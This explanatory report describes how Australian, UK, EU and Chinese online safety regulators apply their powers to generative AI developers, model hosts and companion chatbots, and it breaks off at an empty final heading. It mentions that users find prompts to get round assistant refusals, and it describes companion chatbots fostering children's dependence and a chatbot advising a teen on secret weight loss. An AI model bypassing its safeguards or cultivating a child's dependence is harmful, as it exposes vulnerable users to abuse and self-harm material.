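# How online safety regulators are extending their powers to generative AI developers

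## What do online safety regulators do, and why did generative AI not fit their laws?

An online safety regulator is a public body that enforces duties on internet services to limit illegal or harmful content. Governments created these bodies, or gave the job to an existing regulator, to police social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Since about 2023, regulators have also applied their laws to companies that build, run or distribute generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The laws have fit generative AI poorly because of how they describe the internet.

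Australia's eSafety Commissioner began in 2015 as an office for children's safety. It now works under the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect on 23 January 2022, according to eSafety's *Regulatory guidance*. In the UK, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 and gave enforcement to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting, telephones and post. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a national coordinator in each member state supervises most of the rest. China's Cyberspace Administration has by far the widest remit of the four. It handles political censorship, data protection and network security as well as harm to children, under a Cybersecurity Law in force since 2017 and many regulations of its own.

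Some of these bodies compare notes. Regulators from nine countries, among them Australia, the UK, Ireland, France and Korea, belong to a Global Online Safety Regulators Network founded in 2022, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Niamh Hodnett appointed Chair of Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2025). The statutes differ a good deal in detail, but the powers come from a common stock:

- Codes turn a general duty into particular measures. In Australia industry bodies draft an industry code, and eSafety either registers it or writes a binding industry standard instead, as eSafety's *Industry regulation* explains. In the UK Ofcom writes the codes.
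- Risk assessments oblige a company to work out how users might meet harmful content on its service, and to act on what it finds.
- Information powers compel answers. A company that gives Ofcom an incomplete or late reply can expect a fine. eSafety can also obtain basic subscriber details behind an anonymous account, a power listed in the Department of Finance's *eSafety Commissioner*.
- Removal orders take down an identified item. The 2021 Act cut the time for compliance in Australia from 48 hours to 24, according to the *Online Safety Act Fact sheet*, and eSafety's *Online Content Scheme* (2025) adds notices that delete a search link or pull an app. Ofcom does not order single posts down. It requires platforms to have the staff and systems to remove illegal ones quickly.
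- Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue in the UK and 6% in the EU.
- Blocking is the last resort. Ofcom must ask a court to make broadband providers cut off a site, and Ofcom (2026) called this a step "not one we are likely to make routinely".

All six powers rest on the assumption that one party makes a piece of content and another carries it. The UK Act's central category is the user-to-user service, where users can encounter content that other users generated or shared. Under the Australian Act, a user posts material by making it accessible to other users. The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information provided by a recipient of the service. Chinese rules from 2019 divide the parties into content producers, content platforms and content users. This assumption worked well enough for social media. Uploaders are numerous, often anonymous and frequently abroad,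 while the platform is a known company that can find and delete the item, so legislators put most of the duties on the platform.

### One fake image and four parties

Suppose a man wants a fake sexual image of a woman he works with. He downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's involvement. He gets it from a model host, a site where users upload and download models (Hugging Face is the best known). The model developer is the company that trained the model, perhaps two years earlier and on another continent. The man runs the model on his own computer, gives it a few of the woman's holiday photographs, and posts the result on a social network, the platform that carries the output.

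The fourth role is the AI service provider, a company that offers a generative model to users through an app, website or interface. Nobody fills this role in this version of the story, because the man ran the model himself. If he had instead paid a nudify service, a tool that uses AI to make sexual or nude images of real people from ordinary photographs, that service would have been the provider, and he would not have dealt with the model host.

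One company can hold several of these roles at once. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable general-purpose models. They train these models and also run the services built on them. Google also hosts other people's AI-generated content on YouTube.

The traditional duties fall very unevenly on the four parties. The table below applies the UK Act to the image, except in the row on removal orders, which uses an Australian power.

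| Duty | Model developer | Model host | AI service provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | No | Arguable, since users upload files for other users | Only if users can share output with each other, or the tool searches the web | Yes |
| Remove the image when ordered | Has no copy | Has no copy | Usually has no copy that others can see | Yes |
| Keep children away from pornography | No | No | Yes, if the tool can generate it | Yes, if the platform allows it |

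In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom wrote that AI material shared by users counts as user-generated content, just as human-made material does, whether the user created it on the platform or elsewhere. This is a strength of the older laws, because a platform must deal with a picture without anyone having to prove that a model produced it, or which one. But deleting the picture removes only one copy. The user can make another in a minute, and none of the duties in the table cover the model on their computer.

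Model hosts are a harder case. Ofcom's letter defines user-generated content to include "other forms of data" that one user uploads and others can encounter. A model file seems to meet that description, so a model host may well be a user-to-user service. That classification would have limited effect, because the heaviest duties concern illegal content, and a general-purpose model's parameter file does not depict anyone. Australia has addressed this by making model hosts a separate category in its rules.

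If a nudify service can produce pornography, UK law requires its provider to use highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable method of verifying or estimating a user's age. That duty protects children who might see such pictures but not the woman in the photograph, because an adult who passes the check can still make images of her. The gap became a public controversy in early 2026, when Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok but could not investigate xAI, Grok's developer, for generating illegal images in its standalone service.

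Criminal law does apply to the man himself. In the UK, it is an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one. Police and prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing these laws, and they have to find him before they can act.

The developer has no duties in this case. It neither published nor carried the image, and it could not recall the model's weights once they were public. Laws of this kind hold a frontier developer responsible for the service it runs, but not for having trained the model. A developer that only releases weights may therefore have no responsibility under them.

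### A conversation with no second user

The worked example ends in a post, but much use of generative AI does not. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot app for ways to lose weight without her parents noticing, and the chatbot provides them. The statutory terms barely apply to this exchange. She is the only user, so no other user can encounter the reply. Nobody uploaded it, since the system composed it from her prompt. There is also no post at an address where a moderator could find it and take it down. The company may keep a log of the conversation, but the log is private and other people don't come across it.

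Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls entirely outside the UK Act if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The Act treats a company as the publisher of what its own AI generates only when that content is pornographic. Its other duties cover what users share with each other and what they find through search.

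Whether the law applies therefore depends on small product features. Ofcom explained in its 2024 letter that a chatbot with a group chat is a user-to-user service, as is a site where users build chatbot characters and offer them to others. Whatever those characters write counts as user-generated content. A tool that draws live results from health websites is a search service. Without any of these features, the same model can give the same girl the same advice, and its provider has no duty under the Act.

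Two events prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of another chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. Ofcom read the Act as covering the clones because users had made them for other users to talk to. That reason would not have applied if a company had written the characters itself and kept every conversation private, even though the effect on a grieving family would have been almost the same.

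Removal powers are also hard to apply to chatbots because the wording of a reply changes each time a question is asked, so an order against one reply would leave the next untouched. Preventing similar replies requires changing the model, or the filters and instructions around it. Sometimes no single reply is objectionable. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) discusses Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. The concern there is how an interaction develops over weeks. For example, a child might keep bringing quarrels with friends to a chatbot, receive only harmless answers, and stop talking to the friends. A regulator that judges content item by item would have trouble detecting this pattern. Researchers have not established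 how often it happens or how it affects children.

### Why regulators moved in anyway

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, reported that 81% of children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Accounts of the survey differ on which children the 81% describes. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives ages 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age gives internet users aged 8 to 17, the age range of the 2,004 children in the sample. On either reading, chatbot use is now common among British schoolchildren, and 35% of the children who use chatbots do so every day.

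Most of that use is mundane. Among child users, 53% had turned to a chatbot for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, the latter being roughly 7% of children online in the wider age band. Other answers suggest more intimacy than that figure. A little over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had role-played with a chatbot, which could include asking it to act like a person and make decisions, according to bdnews24.com's *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions* (2026), a news report in Bengali. Among adults, 12% had talked with AI characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes. The survey measured what people said they did and cannot show that any of them came to harm.

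The market for dedicated companions is sizeable too, though harder to measure. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimated that AI companion platforms received between 46 million and 91 million UK visits a month, and compared this with an average of 67.3 million monthly visits to Instagram in early 2025. The comparison probably overstates the relative popularity of companion platforms, since most people open Instagram in its app and a count of web visits would miss them. Sessions on companion sites were also short, averaging about three and a half minutes worldwide. Romantic and sexual companion sites received 44% of the UK visits, against 30% globally, which may be more telling than the total number of visits.

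Sexual content also gave Ofcom grounds to investigate a companion chatbot. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Novi's age checks kept children from pornography. Novi's chatbot had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, as SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reported. The Act did not allow Ofcom to investigate whether the product encouraged lonely people to depend on it. A focus on companion apps would also miss most of the teenagers concerned. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argued that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, which they treat as a confidant and not as a romantic partner. If that is right, the companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, in their role as AI service providers.

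Synthetic abuse images gave regulators another reason to turn to generative AI. Existing laws already covered AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the UK, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime whether a camera or a model produced it. Platforms had to remove such images from the start. But regulators had no power over the tools that kept producing new ones, and takedown alone looked less adequate with every improvement in freely available image models.

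Some legislators have since begun to change what counts as harm. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care that requires providers of AI chatbots, social media, games and apps to address risks from their features and tools as well as their content, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. While the bill was before the lower house, the independent MP Kate Chaney won government support for an amendment on chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment adds this behaviour to the definition of harmful material and conduct from which services must protect children, but does not stop children from using chatbots in general.

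## How do Australia's codes and standards classify AI services?

Australia sorts AI services into categories and assigns duties to each. The categories come from an industry standard that eSafety wrote in 2024 and industry codes that it registered in 2025. Both grew out of a process that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 11 April 2022, eSafety asked eight sections of the online industry to draft codes on the most serious harmful material by 9 September, according to the explanatory statement from the eSafety Commissioner (2024).

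In mid-2023 eSafety registered five of the eight drafts and rejected two, mainly because they did not require email and file-storage companies to look for known CSAM. One rejected draft covered messaging, dating and gaming services. The other covered "designated internet services", the Online Safety Act's catch-all for websites and apps that fit no other category, including online file storage. eSafety sent the eighth draft, for search engines, back to industry because Microsoft and Google were building generative AI into search, and registered a revised version that September.

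eSafety then wrote its own standards to replace both rejected drafts. The catch-all standard is the one that matters most for AI. It covers "some services which deploy or distribute generative AI models", in the words of the eSafety Commissioner's *Industry standards to tackle worst-of-the-worst online content a key step closer* (2024). eSafety registered it on 21 June 2024, and it took effect six months later, on 22 December.

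The standard concerns material that Australian classifiers would refuse to classify, which makes it illegal to sell or screen. Class 1A is child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material and extreme violence. Class 1B is other material that promotes or depicts serious crime, or gives detailed instruction in crime or illegal drug use.

### The "sufficient controls" test

The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has two categories made for AI. One is the "high impact generative AI DIS", where DIS stands for designated internet service. A service falls into it if all of the following are true:

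1. It "uses machine learning models to enable an end-user to produce material".
2. It is "capable of being used to generate synthetic high impact material".
3. It lacks controls that make the risk of such use "immaterial".

"High impact" here takes its meaning from the national classification scheme. It covers films and games that classifiers would rate X18+ (explicit sex between consenting adults) or refuse to classify, and publications at the equivalent levels. Publications include written matter, so a text-only chatbot can also generate high impact material, such as detailed instructions for a violent crime.

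Almost any general-purpose model meets the second condition, because someone could in principle use it to produce something on that list. The third condition therefore largely determines which models fall into the category. A provider with good enough safeguards falls outside it and avoids most of its duties, which gives providers a reason to invest in safeguards. Pornography sites with user uploads lack this incentive, because the standard puts them in the highest risk tier whatever precautions they take.

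The standard is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. In a plain-language fact sheet, the eSafety Commissioner (2024) described the category as services without "sufficient controls to reduce the risk" of generating such material. The legal text is stricter. Almost any filter reduces risk, but the standard requires the remaining risk to be immaterial, a word it does not define. A frontier assistant refuses most requests for criminal instructions, yet users have repeatedly found prompts that get round these refusals. Because nobody certifies the controls in advance, the provider initially judges for itself whether the remaining risk is immaterial.

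A provider that judges itself outside the category is still running a designated internet service. Unless another exemption applies, it must assess the risk that Australians will use the service to generate or find class 1 material, and place the service in Tier 1 (high risk), Tier 2 or Tier 3 (low risk). The assessment must consider AI-generated material and the controls against it. The provider must write down its reasons, and eSafety can demand the document.

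### What the two AI categories require

The other AI category is the "model distribution platform", which this report calls a model host. To qualify, a site must have "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and must let users upload models. A host stays in this category even if it has good safeguards. Letting visitors run a model on its site does not make a host a high impact generative AI service.

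The main duties are as follows, with a low-risk service for comparison.

| Duty | High impact generative AI service | Model host | Tier 3 service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Before a change that could raise it | Before a change that could raise it | At the start, unless the standard pre-assesses it as low-risk |
| Set terms of use against class 1 material | Yes | Yes, with extra terms for uploaded models | No |
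| Detect and remove known CSAM and pro-terror material | Yes | No scanning duty, but must act on what it learns of | No |
| Stop misuse of models | Must prevent the worst outputs, and test for them | Must deter and disrupt misuse | No |
| Take complaints from users | Yes | Yes, including about output from its models | No |
| Report on compliance when eSafety asks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notify eSafety of new features that significantly raise the risk of high impact output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

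As the risk assessment row shows, the riskiest AI services do not have to do the routine assessment required of an ordinary website. This is because the assessment determines which duties apply, and the standard already sets the duties for these services. They must still do an assessment before making a material change, unless the change will not increase the risk.

High impact generative AI services have the heaviest duties. Their providers must have systems that prevent the AI from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. They must regularly test their models for that risk, then promptly adjust the models or add safeguards. They must make AI output distinguishable from other material, for instance by embedding a marker of its origin. They must show users who look for images of child abuse a prominent warning that such material is criminal. Providers whose service averaged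 at least a million monthly users in Australia over the previous year must also fund work on better safety technology.

The provider's systems must be able to detect CSAM automatically in training data as well as in prompts and outputs. This duty falls on whoever runs the service, even if that company rented or downloaded a model that someone else trained. Under a note in the standard, a provider without enough visibility or control over its model has to rely on whatever other systems are available to it. A small app built on another company's model, for example, can filter prompts and outputs but cannot inspect training data it has no access to. The note does not transfer the duty to the company that trained the model.

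eSafety's view of all this depends largely on asking. It could not demand a compliance report until the standard had been in force for a year, which meant 22 December 2025. It may ask each service for one report in any 12 months, and the provider has two months to reply. The report must give the volume of child exploitation and pro-terror material the provider found, how it found it and what it did next. A model host must also count the models that broke its terms. Some information should arrive unprompted. If someone complains that a high impact AI service is breaking the standard and is unhappy with the response, the provider must refer the complaint to eSafety once it learns of this. Every provider must also give notice of risky new features. That notice extends to features that a provider removes or disables, so a company that switched off a safety filter would arguably have to tell eSafety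 if the risk rose significantly.

A company that breaches the standard faces a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. Parliament set that figure in late 2024, shortly before the standard took effect; the previous maximum was less than A$1 million. The same maximum applies to industry codes. eSafety can seek the penalty as soon as a company breaches a standard, but if a company breaches a code, eSafety must first direct it to comply and can seek the penalty only if it disobeys.

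### Four firms under the 2024 standard

The "immaterial" test is aimed at mainstream assistants with filters. Suppose an assistant blocks sexual images and refuses to give instructions for terrorism, and its developer tests the model before each release. If the remaining risk is immaterial, the assistant falls outside the high impact category and probably ends up in Tier 3, where the developer has to do little beyond keeping records, answering eSafety's requests for documents and reporting risky new features. If the filters prove easy to evade, the assistant was in the high impact category all along, and its developer has been breaching a long list of duties. An assistant that deliberately offers explicit images to adults is in the high impact category regardless of its other filters, because X18+ material counts as high impact.

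The same developer may also sell access to its model to businesses that build it into their own products. The standard classes services that provide pre-trained models for this purpose as "enterprise" services, which are automatically Tier 3. The customer that offers the model to the public has the main duties. A frontier developer can therefore have different obligations for the same model, depending on how Australians access it.

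The eSafety Commissioner's fact sheet gave nudify services as an example of the high impact category, but referred only to "some apps" that lack effective controls to prevent their use on children. Classifiers would refuse a sexualised image of a child, so a tool that will undress a child in a photograph is plainly in the category. A tool that generates explicit sex between adults is also in it. But a still picture of a naked adult, without sexual activity, may fall below the X18+ level. Even when a service is in the category, its duty to prevent outputs covers only child exploitation and pro-terror material. It does not have to refuse a photograph of an adult woman, so the colleague in the worked example would have to look to other laws. eSafety has since used these duties against a nudify company whose tools had produced images of Australian schoolchildren.

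A model host that accepts uploads falls in the second category. Its terms must require account holders to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of someone using each model they upload to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. When the host learns of a breach, it must enforce those terms, and in court it would have to point to evidence of what it did. If it learns that people are using a model to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which includes limiting access to the model. Hugging Face later changed its terms to meet these requirements. The standard affects an open-weight developer's choices about its own model only through the developer's private contract with the host.

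A developer that publishes model weights only on its own website falls into neither AI category. The site makes models available, but users cannot upload to it, so it is not a model distribution platform. The other category requires the service itself to use a model to enable someone to produce material. The site only supplies a file, which the visitor runs on a computer elsewhere. Even if a regulator argued that supplying the file "enables" the visitor, the site would still not be using the model. It is therefore an ordinary website, most likely in Tier 3. The developer must keep records and answer requests for documents, but it need not test the model or publish terms against its misuse.

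That result is hard to defend on risk grounds. The same file is equally dangerous on a shared site or the developer's own, and a host can at least withdraw a model that people are misusing. The gap is smaller in practice because most open-weight developers want a large host's audience. But if someone else copies the weights to a host, that person is the account holder who must have taken steps to reduce misuse, even though they had no part in training the model.

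### Vague categories and overlapping tests

Industry bodies have complained that the categories are vague and that the tests overlap. *Draft DIS and RES Standards* (2024), from the telecommunications industry association Communications Alliance, responded to eSafety's consultation drafts. In November 2026, DIGI, which represents internet companies, was still objecting to vagueness, this time in the law that will replace the standard. Its interim managing director, Jenny Duxbury, said the law left "businesses unclear on how to comply", according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026).

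The standard gives this complaint some support. It defines "high impact material" in two ways, one for generative AI services and a broader one, starting at R18+, for all other services. A chatbot inside a search engine could come under the search code or this standard. A company that sells a model to businesses and also runs a public assistant falls into two categories, and a site where people create and share chatbot characters may resemble a social network. For most overlaps, the standard places the service in the category, or under the other code, that best matches its predominant purpose. This test works better for a file store than for an assistant that one person uses to write code and another uses for company.

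eSafety responded with revisions and explanation. The eSafety Commissioner's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) accompanied the final text. The eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Industry Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2024), about seventy pages long, followed in November, a month before the standard took effect. The final text also has limits that help providers. A company need not use a particular detection technology if that is not technically feasible or would weaken encryption, although it must then take appropriate alternative action.

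Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Many duties require what is "appropriate", which the standard defines by how far a measure serves online safety and whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach. A fixed list of filters written in 2024 would be badly out of date by now. Vagueness is much harder to justify for "immaterial", because that word determines whether a service has the heavy duties at all, and a provider could reasonably expect to know this before launch. A published benchmark, such as a failure rate under a specified test, would have given providers a target to meet and eSafety a threshold to enforce.

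### The 2025 codes: pornography, self-harm and companions

The 2024 standard does little about a child who sees lawful pornography or asks a chatbot about self-harm. A second set of codes, drafted by industry, deals with those cases. eSafety registered the last of them, including those that matter most for AI, in September 2025, and these have applied since March 2026. The codes cover pornography, high-impact violence and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Most of this is legal for adults, so an AI service may produce much of it for them but must protect children from it. The standard, by contrast, bars AI services from producing the material it covers for anyone.

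Schedule 6 is the code for designated internet services. According to the overview in eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), it sorts services by type, as the 2024 standard does. Enterprise and general-purpose services count as Tier 3 without any assessment, and file-storage services have their own table of measures. A "high impact class 2" service must assess its risk unless it is devoted to such material, in which case it is automatically Tier 1. This label is easily confused with "high impact generative AI", and a company may need to check its product against both.

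The codes also apply to AI companions. Providers of companions that can produce sexual conversation or self-harm material must keep it from children, either by stopping the chatbot from generating it for them or by using age assurance. Asking users to tick a box declaring that they are over 18 is not enough. A company that filters the material out can admit everyone without asking their age, but one that wants to sell erotic role-play to adults must check users' ages.

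Australia's codes go further than the UK Act in the case of the fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot how to lose weight in secret, because they apply even if nobody else will see the reply. A reply that encourages or instructs her in disordered eating is the kind of material the codes were written to keep from children. Proving a breach would still take a lot of work, since it requires showing what the chatbot tends to tell children and that the provider's measures fell short.

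The codes are much less useful against a companion chatbot that never mentions sex or self-harm. A chatbot can tell a lonely twelve-year-old every evening that it missed her and that her friends do not understand her, and these statements would not necessarily count as pornographic or harmful under the codes. Parliament turned to that problem in late 2026.

### The Digital Duty of Care

By then the government had decided to replace the whole system. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports that an independent review found that codes and standards gave important protections but were "no longer sufficient". The review recommended a general duty on services to prevent foreseeable harm, as in the UK and the EU. The government published a draft bill on 8 September 2026. Consultation closed two weeks later, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*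 (2026).

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October with Kate Chaney's chatbot amendment. The amendment covers chatbot output or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages a child to depend on the chatbot instead of on other people, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The evening before the vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called stories of people naming a chatbot as their best friend a "huge wake up call".

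To meet that wording, a chatbot must both simulate intimacy and encourage dependence. One that plays a sympathetic character in a story may do only the first, and a homework assistant may do only the second. The words "in place of human relationships" narrow the clause further and may be the hardest part to prove. A lonely child who talks to a chatbot for hours may have been lonely before, so a regulator would need evidence about what the product encourages, such as messages that discourage the child from logging off. The quoted wording describes conduct and does not mention products sold as companions, so it could cover a general assistant that a teenager treats as a confidant. Telecompaper described the target as chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, which would be a narrower test if the final text required proof of design.

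The Senate was less certain to agree, because the government has no majority there and the opposition was against the bill. The government made a deal with the Greens, and on 25 November the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The House gave its final approval the same day, by 97 to 43. The Greens obtained higher penalties of A$109 million or 5% of a company's global turnover, whichever is greater. Even A$109 million is more than double the current maximum. The Act also lets users sue platforms, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Senate removed the chatbot clause, so it very probably remains in the Act.

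The Act requires chatbot providers, like the other companies it covers, to assess their risks in writing every year and strengthen protections for under-18s (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Good filters used to remove most of a mainstream assistant's obligations, but under the Act they are a way of meeting the duty.

One schedule of the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the September draft, would repeal the existing industry codes and standards, including the two AI categories and the express duties on sites that distribute models. The 2024 standard named these model hosts and set out their duties. The bill's general duty may well cover them, although the government's non-exhaustive list of covered services, as reported by ABC News, mentions games, apps and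 AI chatbots but not model hosts.

The draft also gave eSafety a new power to order an app store or search engine to remove a nudify app, or links to it, if the app's predominant purpose or use was to generate fake nude material. The company would have 24 hours to comply. The power would begin the day after royal assent, the formal step that turns a passed bill into law.

The draft law set the duty of care to start twelve months after royal assent, on the same day as the repeal of the codes and standards, and The Express Tribune reported a one-year wait for the law as passed. AI companies in Australia must therefore still follow the 2024 standard and the 2025 codes until about the end of 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the new law if his party wins the 2028 election. Repeal might mean that the duty of care applies for about a year or less, and his government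 would have to decide whether to bring the old categories back.

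## What can regulators find out by demanding answers from AI companies?

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require AI companies to disclose what it cannot see from the outside, such as whether they filter their training data and how many people they pay to deal with abuse. Its main tool is the transparency notice, a legally binding demand that a company report how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The communications minister sets these expectations, under which providers should take reasonable steps to keep users safe, limit access to harmful material, handle complaints and cooperate with eSafety. In May 2024 the minister added an expectation about generative AI.

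A company faces no penalty for failing to meet the Expectations, but if it fails to answer eSafety's questions about them, it faces penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. The regulator can therefore use a notice to ask about practices that the law leaves to the company. For example, no Australian rule sets a minimum number of moderators for a chatbot service, but a company that receives a notice must say how many it has.

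eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that a notice can require a single report or a series. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that must report every six months on how they tackle child sexual abuse material, according to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026).

Ofcom's power to demand information is stronger than eSafety's. The UK Act lets Ofcom question anyone who appears to hold relevant information, which allowed it to question xAI as well as X in 2026. It can require a company to run a test while Ofcom staff watch remotely. It can also make the company name a senior manager, who may be prosecuted if the company gives a false reply or none at all. But Ofcom mostly uses the answers in its own investigations and keeps them confidential, whereas eSafety collects answers largely to publish them.

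### Three months at four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind four AI companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. Character.AI was the largest, with a reported 160,000 or so monthly users in Australia that June. The questions covered 1 July to 30 September 2025. eSafety asked what data each model had been trained on and how the company had fine-tuned it, meaning adjusted it with further training. It asked about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output, and about checks on users' prompts and the model's replies. It also asked about age checks, staffing and what happened to users who broke the rules.

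eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, reported that none of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on users to state their own age at sign-up, or on age ratings in app stores. Apple's store enforced its ratings only if a parent had switched on parental controls. When Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi found users below their minimum age, they permanently banned or suspended them. Chai did nothing.

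The companies differed widely on most other points. In the table, "abuse material" means child sexual exploitation and abuse material that is not yet in any database of known images, except in the row on user reports, which covers both known and new material.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None |
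| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
| Checks prompts for abuse material | All models | Some models | 67% of models | 56% of models, by keyword only |
| Checks replies for abuse material | All relevant models | All relevant models it hosted itself | 50% of models | None |
| Confirmed reports: abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 | Not in its terms |
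| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | Not in its terms |

The last three rows count reports from around the world that the company confirmed as breaches of its own terms. These counts are a poor guide to which service was most dangerous. Character.AI had far more users than the others and 16 moderators to confirm reports. Chub AI could not count content that its terms did not prohibit, and all 47 of its reports came from specialist organisations and concerned drawings. Nomi did not let users share their characters, so other users had little chance to come across a sexual one and report it.

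The companies' answers about what they did after detecting a problem are more revealing. Character.AI showed users sources of help when it detected self-harm in their prompts, but eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not. Nomi imposed seven-day suspensions on people who repeatedly asked for child abuse material, which eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported such material to police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house to which US companies must report it. Character.AI reported known images that users uploaded, but not prompts asking for new ones. Before Chub AI left Australia, it told Australians searching for some companions that the law restricted the content, and added "Please use a VPN" (software that disguises a user's location).

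None of the companies used sentiment analysis, which tries to detect distress from the tone of a conversation. Chai told eSafety that it deliberately avoided the technique because it works poorly for fiction, where a character's misery can look like the user's own. Chai instead used a classifier that tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation. Character.AI said it was developing a sentiment analysis tool.

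### Other people's models

eSafety also learned from the notices where AI companion companies get their models. Character.AI had developed about a third of the models it used, and Chai had developed 44%. Two-thirds of Nomi's were unmodified commercial models. Chub AI used only community fine-tuned models, which people adapt and share on sites such as Hugging Face, and it had further adjusted more than half of them.

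eSafety asked for the name and version of every model but published only these proportions. The public therefore cannot tell which developers supplied the companions that Australian children were using. A frontier developer could be behind several of them without appearing anywhere in the report.

As under the 2024 standard, eSafety expects a company that uses someone else's model to filter prompts and replies even if it cannot inspect the training data. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's models and supplied the safety measures, but Chai said the partner checked only prompts, not replies. eSafety could ask the original developer about training data only if that developer also ran an online service, because the Act allows these notices to be sent only to service providers.

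Three of the four companies trained their models on users' conversations. Chai and Character.AI said they screened this material for abuse, self-harm and pornography. Nomi said it used a classifier to screen for abuse and self-harm. A companion model that learns from sexual or self-destructive conversations may repeat what it learned to another user. Chub AI did not train on its users' conversations. It fine-tuned models on other data, but had checked that data for child abuse material for only 11% of its models.

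### How much did the notices change?

By the time the findings came out, all four services had made changes or promised to. eSafety called the steps on age checks and access positive developments and said they came after the notices, but the dates only partly support that account.

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, fifteen days before eSafety issued the notice, so the notice cannot have caused the block. The company had already blocked its explicit companions for Australians in July. Earlier contact with eSafety or the industry codes registered in September may have influenced the October decision.

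Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. The codes on pornography and self-harm material, which took full effect the next day, seem the more probable cause. Requiring a subscription may deter many children, but it does not verify users' ages.

Character.AI faced the most pressure from outside Australia. On 29 October 2025, thirteen days after the notice, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s worldwide. By then, American families had sued it, including the mother of the teenager who died after his relationship with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered it, along with OpenAI, xAI, Google's parent company and others, to answer questions about child safety. Australia accounts for a small part of Character.AI's audience, so the notice is unlikely to have decided a worldwide policy. The age checks it introduced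 for Australians in early 2026 are easier to attribute to Australian law, though the requirement again came from the codes rather than the notice.

The best argument for the notice comes from Nomi, which had seven employees, none of them assigned to safety. The notice required it to say what checks each of its models had. After the reporting period, Nomi added a hidden instruction telling every companion to refuse child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm. It also reported better detection of both and promised more age assurance. A company that small may well have learned from the questions what it lacked. eSafety did not test whether the new instruction worked.

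The record with large companies gives less reason for confidence. In her *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, eSafety Commissioner Inman Grant said a transparency report had shown eight technology giants "continually failing" to stop predators from using their services. In July 2026, eSafety was still finding "significant gaps" in how platforms dealt with sexual extortion and had not seen adequate responses from several that it had given clear guidance, Xinhua reported. Companies that already answer twice a year seem able to tolerate both the reporting and the bad publicity. The companion companies responded more quickly, but they were smaller and faced a binding code that was about to take effect, so their response is weak evidence of what a notice would achieve alone.

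### X Corp and the cost of an incomplete answer

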